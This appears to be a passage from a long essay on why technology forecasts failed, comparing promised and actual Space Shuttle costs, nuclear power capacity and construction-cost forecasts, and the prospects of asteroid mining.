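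The budget office also limited spending on the shuttle to about $1 billion a year, half of what the fully reusable design needed at its peak. NASA therefore switched to a smaller orbiter with a throwaway fuel tank and solid-fuel boosters. The National Space Society history describes this as a bargain in which the government would spend less right away but more on each launch 15 years later. According to Theurer, the design approved in early 1972 was expected to cost $5.15 billion to develop and $10.45 million a flight, in 1971 dollars.

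The number of flights assumed in estimates for the space shuttle kept changing before any shuttle had flown. In *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972), Mathematica used 514 flights and an alternative of 624. NASA used 581 in its public estimate in March 1972 and 779 in its estimate 13 months later. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, noted the effect in *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973). The claimed saving rose from $5.2 billion to $16 billion between NASA's two estimates.

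### What the doubters wrote

Critics identified most of the weak points in time. In *The Space Shuttle as an Element in the National Space Program* (Shaver, Dreyfuss and colleagues, 1970), analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that the fully reusable design would cost $9 billion to develop, while the official estimate was $5 billion. With about 60 launches a year, it might save $2.8 billion by 1990, out of total space spending of up to $140 billion. The shuttle's launch savings covered its cost by 1990 in only the most ambitious of the eight versions of the national space plan that the analysts compared. They warned that uncertainty in the estimates could wipe out even that gain.

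William Niskanen, an economist in the budget office, said the flight numbers "start at a number that strains credibility and go up from there". Part of the forecast traffic was based on the 1960s, when the Air Force launched many small spy satellites, but it was about to replace them with a few large ones. Donald Rice, an assistant director of the office, called the $4.6 million cost per flight "absurd".

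GAO's auditors compared the shuttle with existing machines and found NASA's assumptions optimistic. NASA expected to need fewer people to launch the crewed shuttle than a smaller, uncrewed Titan rocket, and about as many to maintain it as the Air Force needed for a large cargo plane. It also assumed that it would lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights. The auditors calculated that, at a 10% discount rate and with costs counted to 1990, the shuttle programme would cost slightly more than continuing to use existing rockets. NASA replied that economics had never been the main justification.

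But the doubters were optimistic too. Shaver and colleagues took their figure of 60 launches a year from official plans they considered conservative. They also thought tourists and manufacturers might be going to space within 50 years, but by 2020 only a handful of tourists had been to orbit.

### What a flight actually cost

The shuttle first flew in April 1981 and made 135 flights in 30 years. Its busiest year was 1985, with nine flights. Pielke puts the total cost up to 2010 at $192 billion in 2010 dollars. From 1982 onwards, a flight cost about $1.2 billion on average, or $1.5 billion including development.

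In the same dollars, the $10.45 million promised in 1972 is about $46 million, so the actual cost was about 26 times as high. Development explains little of the difference. Up to and including 1981, the programme had spent about $8.6 billion in 1971 dollars, close to the $8.1 billion that NASA had expected to spend on developing and buying the system. The large errors came afterwards:

| | Promised in 1972 | Actual, 1982–2010 | Actual compared with promised |
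|---|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | 48 | 4.5 | About one eleventh |
| Spending a year (2010 dollars) | $2.2 billion | $5.3 billion | 2.4 times |
| Cost per flight (2010 dollars) | $46 million | $1.2 billion | 26 times |

The promised spending here is the number of flights multiplied by the price of each. If NASA had flown 48 times a year on what it actually spent, each flight would have cost about $110 million, which is more than double the promised price but wouldn't have been a scandal.

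The number of flights mattered so much because most of the spending was fixed. If a programme costs *F* a year however often it flies, and each flight adds *c*, the average cost of a flight in a year with *n* flights is

*F* / *n* + *c*

Pielke's yearly figures fit this closely:

| Year | Flights | Spending (2010 dollars) | Average per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 8 | $4.1 billion | $520 million |
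| 1998 | 5 | $3.8 billion | $760 million |
| 1999 | 3 | $3.9 billion | $1,290 million |
| 2004 | 0 | $5.0 billion | – |

Between 1997 and 1999 the number of flights fell by five and spending fell by about $260 million, or roughly $50 million for each flight cut. This is a crude estimate, because budgets also change for other reasons. But it is close to the promised $46 million, so the planners may have been roughly right about the cost of one extra flight. They were wrong about how many people NASA would have to employ whether the shuttle flew or not.

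At first, the shuttle itself kept the flight rate low, rather than weak demand. By late 1985 customers were waiting, but the presidential commission on the *Challenger* accident found that spare parts and crew training couldn't keep up with even nine flights a year. Technicians had to inspect the heat-shield tiles one by one and remove the engines for maintenance. *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the 25th flight, and the fleet did not fly again for more than two and a half years. The government then moved most commercial and military satellites to other rockets. NASA lost a second orbiter, *Columbia*, in 2003.

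Even if the shuttle had worked perfectly, it would probably have run short of cargo. At 48 full flights a year, it would have carried about 1,400 tonnes annually, and nobody in the 1980s had enough satellites to fill those flights.

In 1992 Pielke and a colleague used the shuttle's first eight years to forecast the next 20. They expected eight flights a year at about $800 million each, but the shuttle averaged 4.7 flights a year at about $1 billion each. This outside view was still far more accurate than NASA's original plan.

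### Reuse after the shuttle

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, first landed the lower stage of a Falcon 9 after an orbital launch in 2015 and first reused one in 2017. By 2025 the rocket was flying 165 times a year. SpaceX advertises a launch for roughly $70 million, and a Falcon 9 can carry about 17.5 tonnes to low orbit when SpaceX recovers the lower stage. The table compares approximate prices and costs in 2010 dollars, assuming full loads.

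| | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Von Braun's ferry, fuel only | 90 |
| Mueller's goal for the shuttle (1969) | 220–540 |
| The shuttle as approved (1972) | 1,600 |
| Falcon 9, advertised price | 3,000 |
| Saturn V | 11,000 |
| The shuttle as flown | 41,000 |

The comparison puts the shuttle, which also carried a crew and could bring cargo home, at a disadvantage. Even so, a customer today pays nearly twice as much per kilogram as NASA promised in 1972. SpaceX's own costs are lower than its prices. In 2020 one of its managers put the cost of a launch at $28 million, or about $1,500 a kilogram, which is roughly what NASA promised for the shuttle.

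Falcon 9 succeeded by reusing a different part of the rocket than the shuttle did. The shuttle's designers brought back the orbiter, which had to survive re-entry at orbital speed. SpaceX brings back the lower stage and throws the upper stage away. The lower stage separates at around 2.3 km/s, so it has less than a tenth as much energy per kilogram to lose as the orbiter had. In March 1970 the budget office asked NASA to compare four options, none of which combined a reusable booster with a throwaway upper stage: a fully reusable shuttle, a reusable spacecraft on a throwaway booster, a new throwaway rocket, and the existing rockets.

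SpaceX also created its own demand. Most Falcon 9 flights carry satellites for Starlink, the company's internet service, so the fixed costs are spread over many launches. Mathematica's economists were right that a reusable rocket needs dozens of flights a year, but nobody had included a satellite internet business in the list of missions.

Starship, SpaceX's next rocket, is meant to be fully reusable. In 2022 Musk said a flight would probably cost less than $10 million within two or three years. With 100 tonnes aboard, that would be under $100 a kilogram. By the end of 2025 Starship had made 11 test flights and had not put a paying customer's cargo into orbit. SpaceX has recovered and reused the lower stage. To reach Musk's figure, it also has to reuse the upper stage, which returns at orbital speed, with very little of the between-flight work that held back the shuttle.

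### Which explanation fits

Agar's horizon bias describes the shuttle's enthusiasts better than it describes von Braun, who had the most detailed plan for reaching Mars but thought the journey was a century away. It also needs qualifying, because the work between flights was a known obstacle. Mueller had called it perhaps the hardest problem, and GAO had questioned the staffing. The planners gave this work too little weight and had no reliable way to estimate it, so the fully reusable shuttle resembled one of Rickover's paper reactors.

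Institutions blocked some sound ideas. Von Braun proposed launching a small satellite by 1956, before Sputnik, and the government turned him down. But the Moon landing came eight years earlier than he had predicted because the government wanted to beat the Soviet Union and paid for it. The shuttle's spending limit is the decision most likely to have ruined a good approach, but it was projected only to double the cost of a flight, and the actual cost was 26 times what was promised. The design that the limit ruled out might have been even worse, because one version of its booster was larger than a Boeing 747 and had 12 rocket engines and 12 jet engines to maintain.

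Forecasters also overestimated obstacles. According to io9, von Braun believed that a single-launch trip to the Moon would need a rocket taller than the Empire State Building. Apollo did it with a Saturn V less than a third of that height, partly because hydrogen in the upper stages improved the mass ratio and the fuel for the trip home stayed in lunar orbit while the astronauts landed. The space-medicine expert Hubertus Strughold doubted that people could ever function in weightlessness. In 2003 Bell thought that von Braun's 90 engines would need extraordinary reliability, but Starship has since flown with 39.

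These overestimates of difficulty all concerned whether something could work. Forecasts of the cost and frequency of flights were too optimistic. Even the sceptics at RAND and Pielke's forecast from the shuttle's record assumed too many launches.

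## Nuclear power: were the obstacles unseen, or known and discounted?

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Defenders of the nuclear industry have often said that he meant fusion, which joins light nuclei, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every existing nuclear plant. Strauss championed a secret AEC fusion programme that he could not mention, and his son and some former AEC staff supported this reading.

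The NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, concludes in *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss meant fission. Wellock found no sign in Strauss's papers that he was secretly referring to fusion, and the rest of the speech was about fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very distant prospect.

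However, Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and the electricity companies didn't believe him. One company president called the phrase "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Makhijani (2004), who heads an institute critical of nuclear power, estimates that even with free fuel, households would still have paid 85% of the cost of their electricity, mostly for generating equipment and power lines. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of what nuclear experts expected. Official forecasts of capacity are better evidence, because they gave numbers and dates.

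### Forecasts for 1980

In 1975, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published Goodman and Krymm's article *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, which collected forecasts of how much nuclear capacity the United States would have in 1980. The table gives most of them in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. Actual US capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW.

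| Forecast made in | Expected US capacity in 1980 (GW) | Compared with actual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 times |
| 1964 | 75 | 1.4 times |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.8 times |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.8 times |
| 1970 | 150 | 2.9 times |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.5 times |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 times |

The oldest forecast was the most accurate, though it was too low. The 1974 forecast for 1980 was twice the actual figure, even though it covered only six years. Nearly every reactor that could have been running by 1980 was already on order or under construction in 1974, so the forecasters knew which plants companies intended to build. They misjudged how many the companies would finish in time.

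In a review of 1967, a writer in Resources, the magazine of an American research institute, noticed that the top of each range in the AEC's forecasts for 1980 became roughly the bottom of the next. The AEC forecast 60 to 90 GW in 1964, then raised this to 80 to 110 GW in 1966 and 120 to 170 GW in 1967. Actual capacity in 1980 was below all three ranges. Forecasters who can tell that their next estimate will be higher should normally raise the current one, but doing so here would have made the forecasts worse because the news behind each increase was misleading.

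In December 1963 a New Jersey electricity company chose a reactor for its Oyster Creek site because it expected the plant to compete with one burning coal or oil. It was the first American utility to choose nuclear power on purely economic grounds, according to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983). By October 1967 American utilities had 87 nuclear plants running, under construction or planned, with a total capacity of 58 GW. The plants already running accounted for less than 3 GW.

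Nuclear power's share of new generating commitments then fell from more than half in 1967 to around 15% in the first nine months of 1969, according to Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*. The forecast for 1980 still rose slightly between 1967 and 1970.

More orders came in the early 1970s. Buck writes that events soon overtook even the AEC's raised forecasts, but the supporting figure, 232 GW at the end of 1974, includes reactors that companies had only ordered. *The Nuclear Power Deception* (Makhijani and Saleska, 1996) counts 121 reactors that American companies cancelled after that. In 2000 the United States had 98 GW of nuclear capacity, while the Department of Energy had once forecast 1,200 GW, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

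### Forecasts for the world in 2000

Goodman and Krymm also made a forecast for the whole world. Their main estimate, which they called the reference case, grew less accurate the further ahead it looked:

| Year | Forecast in 1975 (GW) | Actual capacity (GW) | Forecast compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 255 | 133 | 1.9 times |
| 1985 | 663 | 246 | 2.7 times |
| 1990 | 1,355 | 318 | 4.3 times |
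| 2000 | 3,600 | 350 | 10 times |

Goodman and Krymm knew about the obstacles. They listed construction problems, shortages of critical materials and components, financing, licensing, and legal and public acceptance, and wrote that these difficulties had already delayed reactors and made earlier forecasts unreliable. They also noted that the American forecast for 1980 had fallen by about 30% since 1970, although the price of competing fuels was rising rapidly.

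Their article also makes it possible to estimate how much weight they gave these obstacles. Besides the reference case, they calculated a hypothetical maximum of 5,300 GW, which assumed that every constraint specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years and that cost alone would decide what companies built. The obstacles therefore lowered their forecast by about a third:

1 − 3,600 / 5,300 ≈ 0.32

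To reach the right answer, they would have had to lower it by 93%:

1 − 350 / 5,300 ≈ 0.93

In December 1974 the AEC forecast a range for the world's nuclear capacity in 2000, but even the lowest figure, 2,450 GW, was seven times the actual one.

The error arose partly because much of the reference case came from adding up national plans. Goodman and Krymm used national experts' estimates for industrial countries and government targets, where available, for centrally planned economies. They warned that adding such figures ignores how the plans affect one another. If 20 countries each plan to buy parts from the same factory, every plan can look reasonable on its own even though the factory can't supply them all.

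Another reason is that the world needed far less electricity than they expected. They thought nuclear plants would make up close to 40% of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total was around 3,500 GW, of which nuclear power made up 10%. The tenfold error is the product of these two smaller ones:

(9,000 / 3,500) × (40% / 10%) ≈ 2.6 × 4 ≈ 10

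Electricity use had been growing by 7% to 8% a year, doubling about every decade, and forecasters firmly believed this would continue. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes the same mistake in early-1970s forecasts of total American energy use in 2000. Nearly all were far too high, because people used energy more efficiently after the oil shocks. So even a forecaster who judged reactors perfectly could have overestimated how many the world would build.

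### Warnings from inside the industry

Some insiders had doubted from the start that nuclear power would be cheap. Makhijani quotes C. G. Suits, director of research at General Electric, as saying in 1951 that atomic power was "expensive power, not cheap power as the public has been led to believe". Suits expected it to stay expensive for a long time. Other evidence from the period supports this quotation, which Makhijani had an obvious reason to choose. Time reported that Harry Winne, a General Electric vice-president, thought atomic power more promising for ships than for public utilities, which could burn cheap coal. Physics Today's *Commercial Atomic Power* (1952) mentions an industry spokesman who expected cost to be an obstacle for some time.

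Little more than a decade later, General Electric was selling nuclear plants at prices that competed with coal. Under these "turnkey" contracts, the manufacturer built the complete plant for a fixed price and paid for any overrun itself. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse lost heavily on 14 such plants, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). The low prices encouraged other utilities to order plants without a fixed price, so those utilities carried the risk of overruns.

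People could have noticed this at the time. In its annual report for 1966, General Electric told shareholders that earlier commitments to win nuclear customers were still affecting its earnings. It had already stopped offering turnkey plants. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal power company, calculated in 1966 that nuclear electricity would cost 0.24 cents per kilowatt-hour and coal 0.29 cents. By June 1967 its nuclear estimate had risen by 15%, and it described nuclear and coal as about even. An article in Resources reported all this and cautioned that there was too little experience to confirm the projected costs. The AEC raised its forecast by half in May 1967, a few months after General Electric's admission.

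At least one warning was wrong. Resources also reported that a Soviet deputy prime minister, V. Kirillin, had said the Soviet Union would build no more nuclear stations because they couldn't compete with conventional ones. The country went on to build dozens of reactors.

### Why construction cost so much

A reactor earns nothing until it is finished, and meanwhile its owner pays interest on the money already spent. Many studies leave this out and compare overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if builders could finish it overnight. If the owner spends an overnight cost *C* evenly over *T* years and pays interest at a rate *r*, the bill on completion is

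*C* × (e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*)

At 8% interest, a plant with an overnight cost of $5 billion would cost a total of $6.1 billion if it took five years to build, $7.7 billion if it took ten and $9.7 billion if it took 15. American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months. By the late 1970s, the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. Slow construction therefore raised the total cost through interest, even when it didn't raise the overnight cost.

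Companies also ordered most of their reactors before anyone knew what large ones cost. In 1967 the plants already running averaged about 175 megawatts, while those being planned averaged nearly 900. Buyers expected larger plants to produce cheaper electricity. The U.S. Department of Energy study found that real cost figures for the earliest commercial plants became available only after companies had ordered most of the plants that now exist. The buyers of the 1960s were relying on cost estimates for the kind of reactor Rickover had warned about in 1953, one that existed only on paper.

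Manufacturers usually get cheaper at making something as they make more of it. The learning rate is the percentage by which the unit cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. Published estimates for nuclear power range from 1% to 10%. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants and found a rate of −115%, which means that each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Over three doublings, a learning rate of 6% would cut costs by 17%, while the actual rate would raise them about tenfold:

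0.94³ ≈ 0.83

2.15³ ≈ 9.9

An average over many designs could hide learning within each design, so Eash-Gates and colleagues also looked separately at the four standard designs that American companies had built most. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

They then divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 items to see what had changed between 1976 and 1987. The reactor design stayed the same, but indirect expenses, such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the cost increase. The government's cost database listed several reasons in 1988. Safety rules had multiplied, and designers kept changing plans in response. Crews had to redo work, sometimes because construction had started too soon after the engineering, and morale was low.

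Construction crews also became less productive. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of concrete they placed per hour of labour fell by half, and the amount of steel by 40%. In interviews, workers described being unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, had too little room or had to wait for other crews. On two recent American projects, crews placed concrete eight to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume. Checking the reactor's physics or drawings would not have revealed these problems.

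### How much of the cost came from regulation?

Eash-Gates and colleagues give the most specific estimate, but it covers only the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. The building's direct costs more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, another 30% to research and redesign, and most of the remaining 40% or so to falling productivity that was not a direct result of regulation.

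The 30% is probably too low an estimate of everything done for safety. Westinghouse redesigned the building so that air could cool it without operator action, which required a steel shell five times as thick. This was partly a safety improvement, although Eash-Gates and colleagues count it as research and redesign. But direct containment costs were only 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost, so the same percentage may not apply to the rest of the plant.

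Another way to estimate the effect of regulation is to compare plants built before and after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when a reactor core partly melted and the rules became much stricter. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that costs had risen steeply even before the accident. Companies began 48 reactors between 1967 and 1972 and finished them before the accident. Over those years, the overnight cost rose from $600–$900 per kilowatt to roughly $1,800–$2,500. Plants still under construction at the time of the accident cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones, which Pielke blames on rules that changed during construction. The earlier increase shows that the accident was not the only cause of rising costs, but it doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because rules were also changing during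 the 1970s.

Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, took an outside view, setting aside the question of cause. They calculated the full cost of electricity from 99 American reactors and compared it with projections for the next generation. Some projections were so far below the historical medians that Koomey and Hultman thought the forecasters should have to justify them. The cost of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia later gave this view some support. Eash-Gates and colleagues put the initial estimate at $14 billion. The project took 11 years and cost $35 billion, according to *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality*.

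France is a useful comparison because a single state company built standard designs under stable rules. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that even there the last reactors cost about three and a half times as much per unit of capacity as the first. Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used newer figures from the state auditors and concluded that earlier studies had exaggerated the increase. They found that builders learned when they repeated a reactor of the same size and type, and that costs rose mainly when France moved to larger and more complex designs. If they are right, France could have avoided part of the increase by continuing to build the old model.

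Lovering and colleagues extended the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs fell steadily in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, objected that overnight costs exclude the interest added by delays, that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit, and that the French auditors had left out €10 billion of construction-related costs. They also pointed out that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

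In the American Nuclear Society's *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, Lovering later defended overnight costs as a way to compare countries and periods, and agreed that costs had risen in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan. Both sides also accept that trends depend on each country's circumstances. They disagree mostly about whether South Korea is a reliable exception.

| Study | What happened to costs | Role of regulation |
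|---|---|---|
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | US containment buildings more than doubled in cost | About 30% from direct interference on site |
| Lovering and colleagues | Large rise in the US, fall in South Korea | Important in the US after 1979, but no percentage |
| Koomey and colleagues | Rises almost everywhere | One cause among several, with no percentage |
| Grubler | Substantial rise in France | Rules were stable, so changing rules explain little |
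| Pielke | Large rise in the US, modest rises within French designs | Rule changes during construction were the main US problem |

Devanney, who thinks regulators absorbed every saving, could point to the turnkey plants. In *Where did the turnkey contracts go?*, he notes that all but one had an overnight cost below $2,000 per kilowatt in today's money. American builders could therefore once build reactors cheaply, although these plants predate many safety requirements.

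### China

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that nuclear construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. But in China they halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five to six years.

Liu and colleagues think the main cause was that China learned to make the parts itself. It first imported complete reactors, then made simple components, and later made the complex ones that matter most for safety. Some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as imported ones. State-owned companies also borrowed cheaply, sold their electricity at stable prices and could count on further orders.

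Regulation helped because it was predictable. China adopted more advanced safety features after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, yet its costs stayed roughly stable. This suggests stricter rules need not raise costs much if they don't keep changing during construction. However, Liu and colleagues didn't calculate how much each cause contributed, and they warn that exchange rates and inflation make comparisons between countries unreliable. Cheap loans also move some of the cost from the electricity company to the state.

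### Plans and construction in 2026

At the end of 2025 the world had 400 GW of nuclear capacity, only about 50 GW more than in 2000. Reactors produced more electricity than ever, but their share of the world's supply had fallen to 9%, from about 17% in the mid-1990s. These figures come from the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Construction began on 11 reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia. Of the reactors begun over the past decade, 94% were of Chinese or Russian design, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

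Governments are planning for much more. If they all meet their targets, the world will have 1,457 GW in 2050. The association, which represents the industry, divides this total according to how far the plans have got:

| Capacity in 2050 | GW |
|---|---|
| Reactors running today that could still be running | 401 |
| Under construction | 82 |
| Planned | 114 |
| Proposed or possible | 302 |
| Needed to meet government targets, but with no identified project | 559 |

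Nearly 1,060 GW would have to be new. Construction has started on about 8% of that, and more than half has no identified project behind it. The association estimates that construction starts would have to reach about six times their present rate by the mid-2030s. Like Goodman and Krymm's reference case, the total is partly a sum of governments' stated goals. But the association presents it as a measure of ambition and separately assesses how likely each country is to succeed.

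Technology companies that need electricity for AI data centres have also announced plans to finance more than 20 GW of small modular reactors, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures quoted in *Will data centres go nuclear?* (Green, 2026). These reactors are small enough for factories to make many of the parts. Green, a critic of nuclear power, points out that plans are not secured funding. The IEA expects new nuclear plants to supply almost none of the growth in data centres' demand before 2030. By 2035 it expects about 20 GW of new nuclear capacity for data centres worldwide, or 6% of the capacity added for them.

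The American projects are at very different stages:

- In November 2026 regulators allowed the company X-energy to build four small reactors at a chemical plant in Texas. Udinmwen (2026), in *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*, notes that no small modular reactor yet operates commercially in the United States.
- Amazon has the right to buy power from a planned X-energy plant in Washington state, starting with 320 megawatts. At the end of November nobody had applied for a construction permit, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026).
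- The company NANO Nuclear and a developer hope to supply data centres with at least 6 GW by 2040. Their agreement is non-binding and still needs customers, financing and permits, as Walter (2026), in *New nuclear plan could deliver up to 6 GW of power*, reports. NANO Nuclear's reactor produces 15 megawatts, so 6 GW would take 400 of them.
- Owners are also working to restart three closed reactors, according to Hale (2026), in *Three dormant US nuclear reactors are being restarted*. This avoids most of the construction, but there are few closed reactors in good enough condition.

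Adding these projects together to forecast nuclear capacity would repeat the mistake of 1974, when American companies had 232 GW running, under construction or on order but eventually ended up with about 100 GW. NANO Nuclear's plan lacks even the signed orders that many of those reactors had.

### Weighing the three explanations

Agar's view, that a visible route hides its obstacles, fits the orders of the 1960s well. Small reactors worked, larger ones looked like a simple extension, and nobody had finished enough large plants to learn how slowly crews would build or how often they would have to redo their work. His view fits the forecasts of the 1970s less well, because by then the obstacles were in print, often in the same documents as the forecasts. Goodman and Krymm resemble the students who remembered that they usually finished late but didn't use this when predicting their next finishing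 date.

Institutions clearly made American reactors more expensive, and China's experience suggests that better organisation and steadier rules could have kept costs down. But bad institutions can't account for the whole error. Even if they explain all of nuclear power's missing market share, 40% of the world's actual generating capacity in 2000 would have been 1,400 GW, and the forecast of 3,600 GW would still have been 2.6 times too high. Cheap nuclear electricity would probably have increased demand, as Hall would argue, but electricity was also available from coal and gas, and people used much less electricity than forecasters had expected.

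There is less support for the view that forecasters exaggerate obstacles as often as they miss them. The forecast of 1962 was too low, and planners did worry about a uranium shortage that never came. Goodman and Krymm calculated that the known reserves of cheap uranium would be almost exhausted by 1990. They expected hundreds of breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, to be running by 2000, when the world had only a handful. But the shortage never came largely because companies didn't build most of the reactors that would have used the uranium. The planners exaggerated this obstacle because they were too optimistic about the reactors.

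## Asteroid mining: was there ever a complete route?

Rockets and reactors both worked before anyone knew what routine use would cost, but nobody has extracted a saleable product from an asteroid, even at a loss.

### From Cole to Asimov

The idea of mining asteroids is older than spaceflight. In 1903, Tsiolkovsky listed the exploitation of asteroids among 14 steps in the conquest of space, according to the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Origins and Chronology of the Asteroid Retrieval Mission (ARM) Concept*. In their 1964 book *Islands in Space*, the American aerospace engineer Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox proposed sending robotic scouts to the asteroids, then astronauts, and eventually using asteroids to supply raw materials to people in space and on Earth. Cole also studied whether Apollo hardware could carry a crew to the asteroid Eros when it passed near the Earth in 1975, according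 to the National Space Society's tribute to him, also titled *Islands in Space*. The robotic scouting did happen, but late, with a NASA probe landing on Eros in 2001.

Some people in business were confident too. In a 1966 talk, reprinted in The Space Review's *Space commercialization*, one speaker told engineers that industry already had most or all of the technology it needed to exploit the space around the Earth. But the speaker said a programme to capture asteroids was at least ten years away, and that no company could yet attempt it.

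In the 1970s the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed cities in space whose inhabitants would build solar power stations for the Earth. *Toward Distant Suns* credits his meetings and a 1975 NASA study with getting the aerospace industry to take the idea seriously. O'Neill expected to use mainly lunar material, but in *Mining the Apollo and Amor Asteroids* (1977) Brian O'Leary argued that moving a kilogram from certain asteroids to a factory in high orbit would take about as much energy as moving it from the Moon, and might cost far less. Some asteroids also seemed to contain carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen, which the Moon appeared to lack. O'Leary's argument mostly concerned transport, and the factories that would buy the material did not exist.

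Millions of Americans met these ideas as fiction in July 1976, when *National Geographic* published Isaac Asimov's account of a visit, in 2026, to a space station with 10,000 inhabitants. Its raw materials came mostly from the Moon, and Asimov didn't explain who had paid for it. In 2026, about ten people actually live in orbit at a time, and nobody mines the Moon. The Space Review's *Yesterday's Future* (2026) treats the story as a real attempt at prediction, while its earlier article *Prophets of the High Frontier* says Asimov was not necessarily trying to predict anything. The story is weak evidence about forecasters. O'Neill's plans are better evidence, and they depended on the cheap shuttle flights NASA had promised.

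### Five links

A mine needs a suitable asteroid, a way to reach it, a way to extract and separate the product, a way to deliver it, and a buyer who will pay more than all this costs. The table shows how much of this anyone had demonstrated by each of three dates.

| Link | 1964 | 1976 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a suitable asteroid | A few known near the Earth | A few dozen known, with composition inferred from their light and from meteorites | Tens of thousands known, none confirmed to hold profitable ore |
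| Reaching it | No | No | Yes, by government spacecraft |
| Extracting and separating the product | No | No | No |
| Delivering it | No | No, only samples from the Moon | Small samples from three asteroids |
| Selling it at a profit | No | No | No |

Extraction has made the least progress. On Earth, miners dig up ore and then use gravity and either heat or chemicals to separate the valuable part. Most of these techniques use a lot of water. Ian Lange of the Colorado School of Mines says in *Are we on the verge of mining metals from the asteroids above* (Sims, 2025) that it is hard to say whether existing techniques can work in space or the industry will need entirely new ones.

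None of the three sampled asteroids is the metallic type that platinum miners want. In October 2026, a NASA spacecraft was still travelling to Psyche, a large metal-rich asteroid, according to NASA's *Pedal to the Metal* (2026).

### Ten million dollars a gram

NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission brought back 121.6 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023. It cost roughly $1.2 billion, including the launch and years of operations:

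$1.2 billion / 121.6 g ≈ $10 million per gram

This figure is an upper bound on the cost of returning asteroid rock, not an estimate of a mine's costs. Most of the money went to designing a one-off spacecraft, to its scientific instruments and to the people who ran it. NASA would have spent nearly as much if the capsule had held a kilogram, cutting the cost to $1.2 million a gram. A second, identical spacecraft would also have been cheaper than the first.

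Japan's Hayabusa2 mission shows the same effect. The Bloomberg columnist David Fickling put its cost at $157 million for "a single gram", but the capsule held about five grams, so the cost per gram was nearer $30 million.

Shipping raw rock for its platinum would not be worthwhile even if this cost fell a lot. At ten parts per million, a good grade for a platinum mine, 121.6 grams of rock would contain about a milligram of metal, worth around six cents. A platinum miner would therefore have to separate the metal at the asteroid, which nobody has tried.

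### How many asteroids hold ore?

Miners call rock "ore" only if they can extract something from it at a profit. The astronomer Martin Elvis (2013), in *How Many Ore-Bearing Asteroids?*, estimated how many asteroids near the Earth qualify. He started with about 20,000 that are more than 100 metres across, the size at which one would hold roughly $1 billion of platinum and related metals. He assumed that 4% are metallic, that half of those are rich enough, and that spacecraft can easily reach 2.5% of them:

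20,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 10

Elvis called this number highly uncertain. Better propulsion could raise it to about 100. But it could also be much lower, because the 2.5% comes from small asteroids, which astronomers tend to discover only if their orbits bring them close to Earth. Elvis puts the accessible share of the larger known asteroids at 0.1%, which would reduce the ten to less than one.

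Estimates of the number of near-Earth asteroids were once much higher. *SPS Salvage and Disposal Alternatives*, a 1980 report that discussed O'Leary's proposal, put the number over 100 metres at about 150,000.

Water looks more promising. An asteroid only 18 metres across could hold water worth $1 billion at a price of $5,000 a kilogram in low orbit, and Elvis estimated that about 9,000 asteroids contain profitable amounts. But asteroids this small are hard to find, and in 2013 astronomers usually lost track of them within days.

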